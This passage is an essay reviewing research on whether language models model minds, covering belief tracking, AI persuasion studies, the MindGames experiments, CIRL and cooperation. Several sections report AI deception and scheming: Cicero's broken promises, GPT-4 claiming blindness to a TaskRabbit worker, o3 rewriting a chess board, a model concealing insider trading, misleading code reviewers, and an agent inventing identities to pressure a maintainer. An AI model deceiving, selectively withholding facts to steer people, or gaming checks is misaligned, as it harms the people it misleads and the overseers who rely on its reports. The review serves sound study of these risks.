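*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B as they answer questions about short stories with two characters and two containers. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. A model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and should answer that this is unknown when asked what Bob believes it contains.

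The models seem to work out the answer about Carla in four steps:

1. While reading, the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind to appear.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup next to the label for the second drink. It does the same for Bob, the bottle and the beer.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it makes new copies of their labels, looks back for the place where the same pair is stored, and retrieves the label for the second drink.
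4. It uses that label to look back again and retrieve the word "coffee".

If the story also states that Carla can see Bob, the model creates another label that links the two characters. It uses this label to include Bob's actions in Carla's beliefs.

Prakash and colleagues tested this account by copying internal activity from one story into another. Suppose the original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the answer to its question is "coffee". The other story mentions tea first, and its answer is "tea". If the activity copied from the other story contains the answer itself, the model should now answer "tea". If it contains only a label for the first drink, the model should answer "beer", which is the correct answer to neither question. In Llama 3 70B, copying from layers 34 to 52 (stages in the model's computation) produced "beer". Copying from layer 56 onwards produced "tea", because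 by then the model had replaced the label with the word.

Word association alone would not produce "beer" in this experiment, so these models do have a systematic method for tracking beliefs. But Prakash and colleagues studied only stories that the models answered correctly, and in the version with visibility, the text states who can see whom. SimpleToM, by contrast, leaves the reader to infer that nobody can see into a Pringles can. Looking back is also a general method for recalling information from a text, and the same labels could record facts that involve no minds, such as which tool is in which drawer.

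#### Is there a theory-of-mind switch?

Wu and colleagues identified the parameters to which performance on false-belief tasks was most sensitive, leaving out any that were also important for predicting ordinary text. They then replaced these parameters with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters (about 80,000 in a model with eight billion) sharply reduced scores on belief tasks, while the models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Changing randomly chosen parameters had no such effect.

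Further tests suggest that the change damaged more general abilities, not a theory of mind contained in a tiny part of the model. The altered models also became worse at copying out a passage they had just read, and most of them did worse on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way many models represent the positions of words in a text. A model that loses track of those positions in a story will lose track of who saw what, along with much else. The team found no set of parameters with this effect in models that represent position differently, and one of these, Jamba 1.5 Mini, even improved on the belief tasks after the change.

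Both studies found that belief tracking relies on mechanisms that models also use to follow a text, and neither found a mechanism used only for beliefs. A system that modeled only objects would also have to follow text if it learned from chemistry papers. So although a small change can disable belief tracking, that doesn't show that anyone could remove it without harming the ability to follow a text.

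### Are the same models better with objects?

Comparing the two abilities is hard because modelling minds includes modelling objects. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, describe the difference in terms of what a system has to predict. A physical model predicts the next state of the world from its present state and the physical actions taken:

P(next state | present state, physical actions)

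A mental model also has to explain where people's actions come from:

P(action | environment, the person's memory, what the person observes)

People form beliefs by observing the physical world, so the second formula still includes it. A model may therefore fail a false-belief question because it tracked the marble's location incorrectly and never began to infer what Sally believes.

Two of the tests separate these sources of error. Before accepting a household task, Juneja and colleagues gave every agent all the private information and rejected the task if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the tasks would have been impossible even with full information. AI agents could physically complete every remaining task when they all knew everything, so the very low scores on the hard tasks come mostly from divided knowledge. In SimpleToM, the models had enough physical common sense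 to work out that Mary couldn't see the mould, but they went wrong when they had to work out how her ignorance would affect what she did next.

On this evidence, AI models track simple physical facts that everyone shares better than they track who knows which facts. But tracking objects as they move around a house is easy compared with designing a virus, and Llama 3's trouble with a move it already knew about shows that poor general reasoning can look like poor theory of mind. These tests also don't settle which ability is stronger overall, because none of them gives a model equally demanding sets of physical and social problems, as Herrmann and her colleagues did with children and apes.

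Among specialised systems, models of the physical world are clearly further along than models of minds. Liu and colleagues note that work on world models, which predict how an environment will change, has concentrated on physical scenes. Their examples include V-JEPA 2 and Genie, neither of which models beliefs or goals. These systems, along with the genome models that designed working phages, show that developers can build useful models of matter without modelling minds. Modelling minds without modelling matter is much harder, because a system could hardly represent Sally's false belief that her marble is in the basket without also representing the marble and the basket.

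## Do AI systems deceive and persuade by modelling minds?

AI systems can change people's opinions and lead them to believe false things, but this does not show that they do it by working out what people think. A printed leaflet can also change opinions, even though every reader gets the same words.

If modelling minds makes an AI system persuasive or deceptive, then improving that ability should make it better at persuading or deceiving, even when its other abilities stay the same. Ding and her colleagues tested a similar idea in children by teaching some of them about beliefs and others about physical objects. It is harder to test in AI. A stronger model may understand people better than a weaker one, but it probably also knows more facts and writes better, so comparing the two doesn't show which ability made the difference. Researchers could instead damage a model's ability to track beliefs,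 but when Wu and colleagues did this, most of the models also became worse at other things.

A cleaner method is to leave the model unchanged and vary the information it is given about its listener. If the model persuades by modelling minds, it should persuade better when that information includes what the listener believes and wants.

### Personal details and plain facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. Across versions of the experiment, the conversation moved opinion an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

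The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. They put a participant's first rating and the reasons for it into the model's instructions. They trained models on conversations that came with these and nine other details, such as age and political party. They also used all these details to choose between possible replies. On average, personal information added 0.43 points, less than other changes did, and no method of using it added more than 1.

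| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Using personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Training with ten times as much computing power (estimate) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking whichever reply a second model expects to persuade best (open models only) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

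The instruction to supply facts was the most persuasive of the eight that the researchers compared. Two others told the model to argue from the listener's own values (moral reframing) or to ask about the listener's experiences and listen without judgement (deep canvassing). Both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. If the models succeeded by modelling minds, these two methods should have been among the best. The number of checkable claims that a model made was a much better guide to its success, explaining 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions and 75% among models that AI companies had already trained for conversation.

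The models may have taken their listeners into account even though personal details produced only a small gain. Every model could read what the participant wrote and respond to it, so it may have been able to infer most of what the extra details added. Knowing who is listening also matters less if the best argument for a policy is much the same for everyone.

The second model in the table learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve candidate replies, and the system sent the one predicted to move the participant's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9.

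Extra facts probably explain only part of that gain. Among the open models, choosing replies this way added 1.15 claims per conversation. Other comparisons in the study suggest that each claim adds about 0.30 points, so the extra claims would explain roughly a third of a point of the 2.32-point gain. The rest may have come from better-chosen replies. The second model is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense because it predicts how people react. But it could make those predictions by linking conversations to ratings, without representing what anyone believes, much as the object-only system might learn which noises draw the guard away from the door.

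### Can skilled humans keep up?

AI's ability to supply facts quickly also seems to explain why it now persuades better than professionals. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The scores below show how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

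| Human persuaders | Human score | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had cash incentives, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. For the coaching, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

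The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write replies of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, and these ratings fell almost twice as far as their ratings of how well it understood them. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

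So the slowed-down AI was only as persuasive as people who have a theory of mind and had good reasons to use it. Either the AI modelled its listeners about as well as the debaters did, or modelling them did little to help either persuade. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, questions or the other person's values than on facts, but they were no more persuasive in these than in the others, which favours the second explanation. But a limit of about 50 words also leaves less room to tailor a message, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

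The same team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI model or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. The AI had instructions to use the same strategy with everyone, explaining in concrete terms what a donation would achieve. Participants still found it more empathetic than the canvassers.

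When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### A game where the wrong fact can backfire

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a model might win ordinary debates by repeating persuasive arguments from its training data, without adjusting them to the listener. In such debates, one more fact in favour of a policy usually helps, so they designed a game called MindGames in which an extra fact can weaken the persuader's case.

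In MindGames, a persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose one of three proposals. In one scenario, the proposals concern AI policy, and each affects safety, the speed of development and public trust. The target may like, dislike or not care about each of these. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them.

Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target prefers C. The persuader reveals that A would speed up development, which the target likes, and that C would make AI systems less safe. The target switches to A. If the persuader then reveals that B would also speed up development and increase public trust, the target switches to B. The persuader therefore fails if it reveals nothing or reveals everything. Which two facts work depends on what the target already knows and values.

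The target in the original experiment was a computer program. It answered questions about its knowledge and values truthfully but volunteered nothing, and it always chose the best proposal based on the information it had. The persuader could see the target's knowledge and values on the screen in the "revealed" version of the game, but had to ask about them in the "hidden" version. People won 29% of the hidden games, while OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than a generous estimate of chance (10%). In the revealed games, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%.

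In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's newer o3 model. They then replaced the program with people, who first role-played assigned values and later followed their own. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
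| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

The games against the program come closest to the test of cause and effect described at the start, because the model, its general ability and the facts it could use were the same in both versions. Telling o3 what the target knew and wanted raised its success rate from 6% to 65%.

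The rules forbade false statements, but the persuader could still mislead the target by choosing which truths to tell. A target who knew all nine effects would choose a proposal that the persuader did not want, so the persuader could win only by keeping the target partly ignorant. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI assistants could likewise steer a user's decision by disclosing only some of the facts.

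Human targets were easier for o3 to persuade than the program was. In the role-playing games with hidden values, o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions about what the target knew or wanted, yet it won half the time. Moore and colleagues worked out that the program, given the same conversations, would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of them. It would also have chosen the human persuaders' proposal in 2% of their conversations, although they had won 34% of their games. To persuade people, neither o3 nor the human persuaders needed the careful selection of facts that the program required.

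The human targets weren't simply gullible, since their choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and were better in 19% of games. When two proposals seemed equally good, the program kept its first choice, while a person could choose the one the persuader wanted as a favour. People also volunteered what they wanted, for example by asking which plan would do most for the environment. So o3 didn't need to plan how to find out their preferences, though it may have used what it learned about them.

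The samples were small, and the 94% in the table comes from 18 games. The researchers also discarded about 60% of the games with human targets, mostly because the target's first choice did not fit the values the experiment had assigned or measured. They say o3's failure against the program might reflect difficulty with planning several steps ahead, or with a partner who volunteers nothing, more than a poor grasp of minds. o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models might ask better questions.

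### Does deception require a model of the victim?

The best-known early case of AI deception is Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. Cicero played 40 online games against people and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. It predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, chose its own moves, and then wrote messages to match its plans.

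Meta's researchers had tried to make Cicero largely honest, but Peter Park and colleagues argued in a 2024 survey that it still deceived people. In one game, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone moved there. Cicero modelled the other players, since it predicted their moves. But to show that this made the deception possible, researchers would have to compare Cicero with a version that wrote equally well without predicting the other players' moves.

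*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists theory of mind among the abilities a system needs in order to deceive. A deceiver has to notice that someone could come to believe something false, choose a message that will produce that belief, and foresee what the person will do as a result. If the victim may be suspicious, the deceiver also has to consider what the victim thinks of it.

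The survey offers little evidence for this. Its one short paragraph on theory of mind cites work on how agents can reason about one another's beliefs, and a study in which theory of mind helped artificial agents use information but could make them less honest. A diagram in the survey includes the weaker claim that such abilities "correlate with deception". That correlation would be unsurprising even if theory of mind played no part in deception, because more capable models tend to be better at many things.

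The survey's definition of deception doesn't obviously require theory of mind either. Chen and colleagues define deception by its effects: a system deceives if it sends a signal that leads someone to a belief at odds with the system's own, the person acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. They say this avoids any assumption about the system's intentions, but the definition still refers to what the system believes, which is hard to establish for a language model.

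The programming model that Wen and colleagues trained could learn to mislead reviewers without representing their beliefs. The reviewers came to believe something false, and the model benefited. Whether this meets the definition of deception depends on whether the model in some sense registered that the code was wrong.

The false claims in the persuasion experiments raise the same problem. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues judged 19% of the models' claims to be inaccurate. When told to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% otherwise. The false claims could be lies, or mistakes a model makes when it tries to produce many facts quickly. One test supports the second explanation. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

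People were also poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether participants thought it had lied. A deceiver with such an audience doesn't have to work out which lies each listener will accept.

Deception may depend more on theory of mind when the victims expect to be deceived. Saad and colleagues assume that it does in their work on Avalon, a game in which two hidden players sabotage a group. They define deception as intentionally leading someone to a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. But they didn't need to build deceivers that reasoned about beliefs. In most of their games, a program gave each player a tactic for the first round, such as half-truths or false accusations. Language models then adjusted the tactics as the game developed and wrote the players'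 lines to fit them. These models may have considered what the other players believed, but the experiment doesn't measure whether they did.

The study offers better evidence about catching deceivers. Saad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of the investigator's reasoning about the other players' beliefs. On new games from the same source, the best trained version identified deceivers better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro and about as well as Claude Opus 5.5. The trained versions also beat the untrained model on twenty games played by people, so they had not just learned the style of machine-written lies. But the examples also included votes and mission results, so the improvement can't be credited to reasoning about beliefs alone.

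### What ape-language research got wrong

Claims about AI deception often describe a model as wanting, knowing or pretending something, which assumes much of what a test of mind modelling is meant to establish. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with people's, is repeating the mistakes of an earlier field.

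In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams tried to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Sarah, the chimpanzee who chose photographs in Premack and Woodruff's experiments, communicated with tokens. Researchers thought they were close to talking with animals until the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He found that a sixteen-sign "sentence" was only a request for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

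Summerfield and colleagues think researchers who study scheming rely too heavily on striking anecdotes, as the ape researchers did. A famous example comes from a test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, an outside group with early access to the model. GPT-4 tried to get a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots by claiming to be blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The full conversation is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher prompted the lie. The *AI Deception* survey cites this case as an example of strategic reasoning without mentioning these details.

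Summerfield and colleagues also object to missing or weak comparisons. In one study, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models could hide their abilities, but it may only show that models follow instructions. Another study reported that models hacked a chess program to avoid losing. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 did this, as it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, and those might just be bad moves.

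Many experiments put a model in a dramatic story with conflicting instructions, such as finishing a task at all costs and also shutting down. A model that sometimes keeps working may look as if it is fighting for survival. But it might waver in much the same way, without alarming anyone, if researchers told it to recommend one dessert and then told it that another was better. The paper adds that a model that can play many characters resembles an actor, whose performance as a gangster is little evidence of how he behaves offstage. Models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them, though the paper argues that sorting other people's transcripts into tests and real conversations isn't the same as knowing that one is taking a test.

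One answer to this criticism is that an anecdote can show that something is possible, even if it doesn't show how often it happens. The researchers who reported that a model had concealed insider trading from its manager said they were claiming only that such behaviour was possible. Researchers can also avoid disputes about what a model wants by studying the effects of its behaviour, as Chen and colleagues propose. Summerfield and colleagues themselves consider scheming possible in principle and say they want better evidence because the risk is serious.

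The incidents of July 2026 also answer part of the criticism. The agent that invented identities to put pressure on a software maintainer was dealing with a real person, and nobody had written a story to tempt it into deceiving him. The UK's AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and his co-authors worked when they wrote the paper, also reported how many runs included unauthorised actions. But the incident doesn't show how the agent chose its lies. It might have worked out what the maintainer would believe, or followed a pattern from the many published accounts of similar attacks.

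### How much influence needs a model of minds?

In political conversations, most of a model's measured influence does not seem to depend on knowing the individual listener. Using personal information increased the average effect by about a twentieth. A model can get much of the remaining effect by making many relevant claims quickly. But it learned those claims from text that people often wrote with readers in mind. For example, a campaigner may spend years learning which arguments change voters' minds, then put those arguments in her leaflets. A model that repeats them benefits from her understanding of voters, whether or not it can model minds itself. A system that modelled only physical objects and had never read such text would not have these arguments to repeat.

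Knowing the individual matters much more when the same message can push different people in opposite directions. In MindGames, the same fact can persuade one target and dissuade another, and o3 rarely persuaded the program without information about its values. Political arguments seem to affect most people in much the same way, which may be why personal details added so little to their persuasiveness.

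This evidence includes no comparable figure for deception. Creating a false belief doesn't always require modelling the victim, as when code happens to pass the usual checks. Keeping up a lie while a suspicious person asks questions probably requires more modelling, since the liar has to track what that person has already worked out.

The storeroom guard could fall into either group. If he is friendly and talkative, a visitor with enough good excuses might get the drum without thinking much about him, because the guard will mention what would persuade him. If he gives nothing away and opens the door only for a reason that fits his orders, the visitor has to find out what those orders are. o3 usually lost against targets like this second guard, asking fewer questions than people did and revealing twice as many facts.

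## Does understanding minds also make an agent safer?

An agent that cannot represent what people want can neither respect their wishes nor cooperate with them reliably. The object-only system that might gas the guard over a leaking drum, for example, would do so because it couldn't represent that he would object, not out of malice. Such cases raise the opposite worry to the one that led Kumar and Garrabrant to urge caution about human models.

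### What an instruction leaves out

Suppose the guard's manager tells a worker to get the leaking drum outside by noon. She doesn't add that he should leave the guard unharmed, use the door instead of knocking down a wall, and keep the drum away from the school next door. She expects him to infer this from what he knows about her and about people in general. AI researchers use the phrase "do what I mean" for a machine's ability to carry out what a speaker intended, even when her words don't fully express it. This takes a human model, because the missing parts of the instruction depend on what the speaker wants.

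If an agent can't model people, someone has to write down the wishes it can't infer, and it is easy to get them wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) cites a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. A system that models only physical objects could follow this strategy perfectly and would have no way to suspect that its owner wanted something else.

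Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of this. They write that explicit objectives usually leave out things people care about, and that it is hard to see how a machine could turn a vague task into a correct specification without modelling humans. They also admit that it is not obvious how to use a system without human models for good. Even if it had mastered theorem proving, or manufacturing that places individual atoms, someone would still have to work out how to use that ability to make the future better, and giving everyone access to the system would not obviously do so.

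The difficulty is smaller for narrow tasks and grows as people leave more decisions to the system. The genome models that designed working phages needed no knowledge of what people want, because scientists chose the task and tested the results.

### Learning what a person wants

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI pursues its goal partly by modeling a human. The older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goal from her behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in using it alone. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning might copy her goal and try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that she acts as efficiently as she would alone, whereas a good teacher would slow down and show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee.

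CIRL instead treats the situation as a game between a person and a robot. A description of the game contains:

- the possible states of the world, and how the two players' actions change them;
- the actions open to each player;
- a reward that depends on the state, on both players' actions and on a number or set of numbers, θ, that describes what the person wants;
- the probability of each starting state and each value of θ, which both players know;
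- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows θ. The robot therefore has a reason to learn what she wants, and she has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two can do as well as possible even if the robot chooses its actions using only the current state of the world and its current probabilities for θ.

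Their worked example concerns office supplies. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each kind. The value of a batch is

θ × (number of paperclips) + (1 − θ) × (number of staples)

where θ may be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly more. If she thinks only about her own batch, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one item of each kind, worth 1. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she has no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. This takes second-order theory of mind on her part, since she has to consider what the robot will think she wants. In the best solution, she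 makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

The example also gives a way to calculate what the robot's human model is worth. The table averages over all values of θ.

| What the robot learns from the person's choice | Average value of the robot's batch |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0 |
| What she prefers, if she thinks only about her own batch | 67.5 |
| What she prefers, if she chooses with the robot in mind | 67.8 |
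| (For comparison: the robot knows θ exactly) | 67.8 |

An object-only system belongs in the first row because, when two new staples appear on the table, it registers only that there are two more staples. Almost all of the improvement comes from simply linking her choices to what she wants, and her teaching adds a little more.

The robot's assumption about how a person's actions reflect her values also has to be fairly accurate. In another experiment, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid to show it which places she valued, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot expected her to be. The robot learned nothing from her route when it expected random behaviour, and it also had trouble when it expected perfect behaviour, because many different preferences lead to the same perfect route. It did best when it expected her to be roughly rational but to make mistakes.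 Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve such games that also works without assuming the person is rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the person used her actions to teach the robot, and the robot did better for her when it treated them as teaching.

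CIRL assumes that the person knows what she wants. Real people often don't, so there is again a gap between what they want and how they judge whether they are getting it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that their best solutions require both players to follow a plan worked out in advance, which isn't feasible with real people.

*Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner* takes the argument further and claims that an AI that tries to learn what people prefer and act on it, and that is also good at science, would have a reason to be careful. A good scientist knows that a model can fail outside the conditions it was built for, and the AI should apply the same caution to its model of human preferences. If a plan would create conditions so unfamiliar that the AI can't tell whether people would like them, it should hold back and study people first, so progress might have to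 wait for surveys of what they want.

This argument supports optimism only about an AI that already aims to satisfy people. The essay predicts disaster from an equally capable AI with a fixed goal that humans wrote. Its author also knows of no way to get the required caution from a neural network alone.

### Cooperation and its uses

Two agents can miss a chance to cooperate even when neither wishes the other harm. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) gives the example of two researchers, Ruth and Carl, choosing which of two problems to work on. Ruth is happy with either problem as long as Carl works on it too, while Carl prefers problem C.

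| | Carl chooses C | Carl chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth chooses C | Ruth 1, Carl 1 | Ruth −0.1, Carl 0 |
| Ruth chooses D | Ruth 0, Carl 0.5 | Ruth 1, Carl 0 |

Carl does better with C whatever Ruth does. If she knows this, she chooses C and both get 1. If she thinks he is equally likely to choose either, C is worth 0.45 to her on average and D is worth 0.5, so she chooses D. Carl still chooses C, so she gets 0 and he gets 0.5.

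Ruth could also learn Carl's choice from experience if they played often, without considering what he wants. Dafoe and colleagues count a strategy that has adapted to other players as a form of understanding, even if it contains no explicit model of them. But they distinguish maintaining a cooperative arrangement from reaching a new one. Experience may be enough to keep drivers on the same side of the road. To reach a new arrangement, the players have to stumble on it or imagine it together, without experience to show that it will work. So an object-only system could be a reliable partner in a settled routine but a poor one when the routine has to change.

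Understanding the other player better sometimes makes cooperation harder. Suppose two players know that their repeated prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten rounds. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, because no later round can reward it. If each knows that the other sees this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. Each step back requires another level of knowledge about what the other player knows. Players who can follow this reasoning all the way defect from the start, while players who lose track of it may still cooperate for a time. Dafoe and colleagues also cite experiments in which people gave more to a common pool when they had to decide quickly, which suggests that more time to think may lead people to consider keeping their money.

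The same skills are also useful for coercion, which Dafoe and colleagues define as getting something from someone through threats or force. An agent that knows what a partner needs can offer her a fair deal, but it also knows where she is vulnerable. An agent that learns to send messages people believe can use that skill to deceive them. The ability to commit to a course of action makes threats as believable as promises. And agents that cooperate well may do so at the expense of everyone else, like the agents that joined forces to attack Hugging Face.

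Dafoe and colleagues propose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to benefit people overall. Their main argument is that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out. If two chess players train equally hard, neither gains much of an advantage over the other. Similarly, if everyone gets better at both deceiving and spotting deception, deception may succeed about as often as before, while everyone keeps the benefits of better cooperation. They add that larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better in the long run than smaller rivals that lived at others' expense.

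The argument that the gains cancel out depends on their being widely shared. If an AI becomes much better at modelling people while people become no better at modelling it, nothing cancels its advantage. The hypothesis is more reassuring when many agents have similar skill than when one far exceeds the people around it. Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for abilities that help cooperation more than coercion, such as using hardware to verify what a machine observed or making contracts that bind both sides.

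There is little direct evidence on whether theory of mind improves cooperation between AI agents. Theory of mind helped simulated traders, and advice on coordination helped the teams in the simulated house, but neither result shows that better theory of mind would make language models better partners in real work. Mirsky and colleagues say a language model may give a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping it consistent or revising it when new evidence arrives. They propose giving agents an explicit record of what each partner seems to believe and want, with the evidence for it. Researchers could then test whether these records help agents anticipate their partners and recover from misunderstandings over time.

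### Knowing what someone feels and being moved by it

A visitor who sees that the guard is frightened might try to calm him or use his fear to get the key. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is identifying and understanding what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Cognitive empathy overlaps with theory of mind, and some researchers use the terms interchangeably. *Autistic traits and positive psychotic experiences modulate the association of psychopathic tendencies* also distinguishes understanding what people think from understanding what they feel. Patients with damage to one region at the front of the brain could still work out other people's thoughts but had trouble understanding their emotions.

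Children with better theory of mind are only slightly more helpful on average, which suggests that understanding others does not reliably lead to concern for them. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged two to twelve and found a correlation of 0.19 between theory of mind and helpful behaviour, which Imuta and colleagues call relatively weak. If both scores follow a bell curve, a child with above-average theory of mind has about a 56% chance of being more helpful than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The association held for helping, cooperating and comforting.

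Theory of mind correlates about as strongly with lying. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged two to fourteen and found a correlation of 0.23. Some of these lies were kind, so the two results don't simply measure good and bad behaviour. They also cannot show what causes what. But they fit the idea that theory of mind helps children do whatever they already want.

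The link between theory of mind and helping isn't the same for everyone either. In *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, a stranger asked young people to do an extra task, which they were free to refuse. Children with better theory of mind helped more, but adolescents with better theory of mind helped less. *Theory of Mind and Young Children's Behaviour* reports a link with helpfulness in girls but not in boys, whereas one earlier study had found it only in boys. These reversals suggest that whether a child helps often depends on something other than how well the child understands minds.

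#### What research on psychopathy adds

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include a lack of remorse, shallow emotions and a tendency to manipulate people. A common theory holds that people with psychopathy understand other people's feelings normally but do not share them, which would explain how some can charm and manipulate others. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* supports the claim about understanding. It reports that prison inmates' overall scores on a test of judging feelings from pictures of people's eyes had no significant relation to their psychopathy scores.

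Other evidence suggests a difference between being able to consider someone's feelings and doing so unprompted. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes a brain-scanning study in which adults with psychopathy watched clips of someone's hand getting hurt. When they simply watched, their brain activity, unlike the comparison group's, did not significantly overlap with their response to real pain. When researchers told them to imagine what the person felt, they showed about as much overlap as the comparison group. The review calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because it relies only on brain activity.

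But the theory is too simple. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) cites two recent meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, with the affective deficits only slightly larger. The results may depend on which traits researchers measure. For *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*, Campos, Rocha and Barbosa (2023) surveyed 515 adults from the general population about three groups of traits.

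| Traits | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Boldness (calm under stress, persuasive, socially dominant) | Higher | Lower |
| Meanness (callous, exploitative) | Lower | Lower |
| Disinhibition (impulsive, poor at planning) | Lower | No clear relation |

Only boldness matches the profile of someone who understands others' feelings well but shares little of them. Even this result is uncertain, because participants rated their own empathy and an earlier meta-analysis found no relation between boldness and cognitive empathy. The research therefore supports the limited conclusion that understanding feelings and sharing them can vary separately but often decline together.

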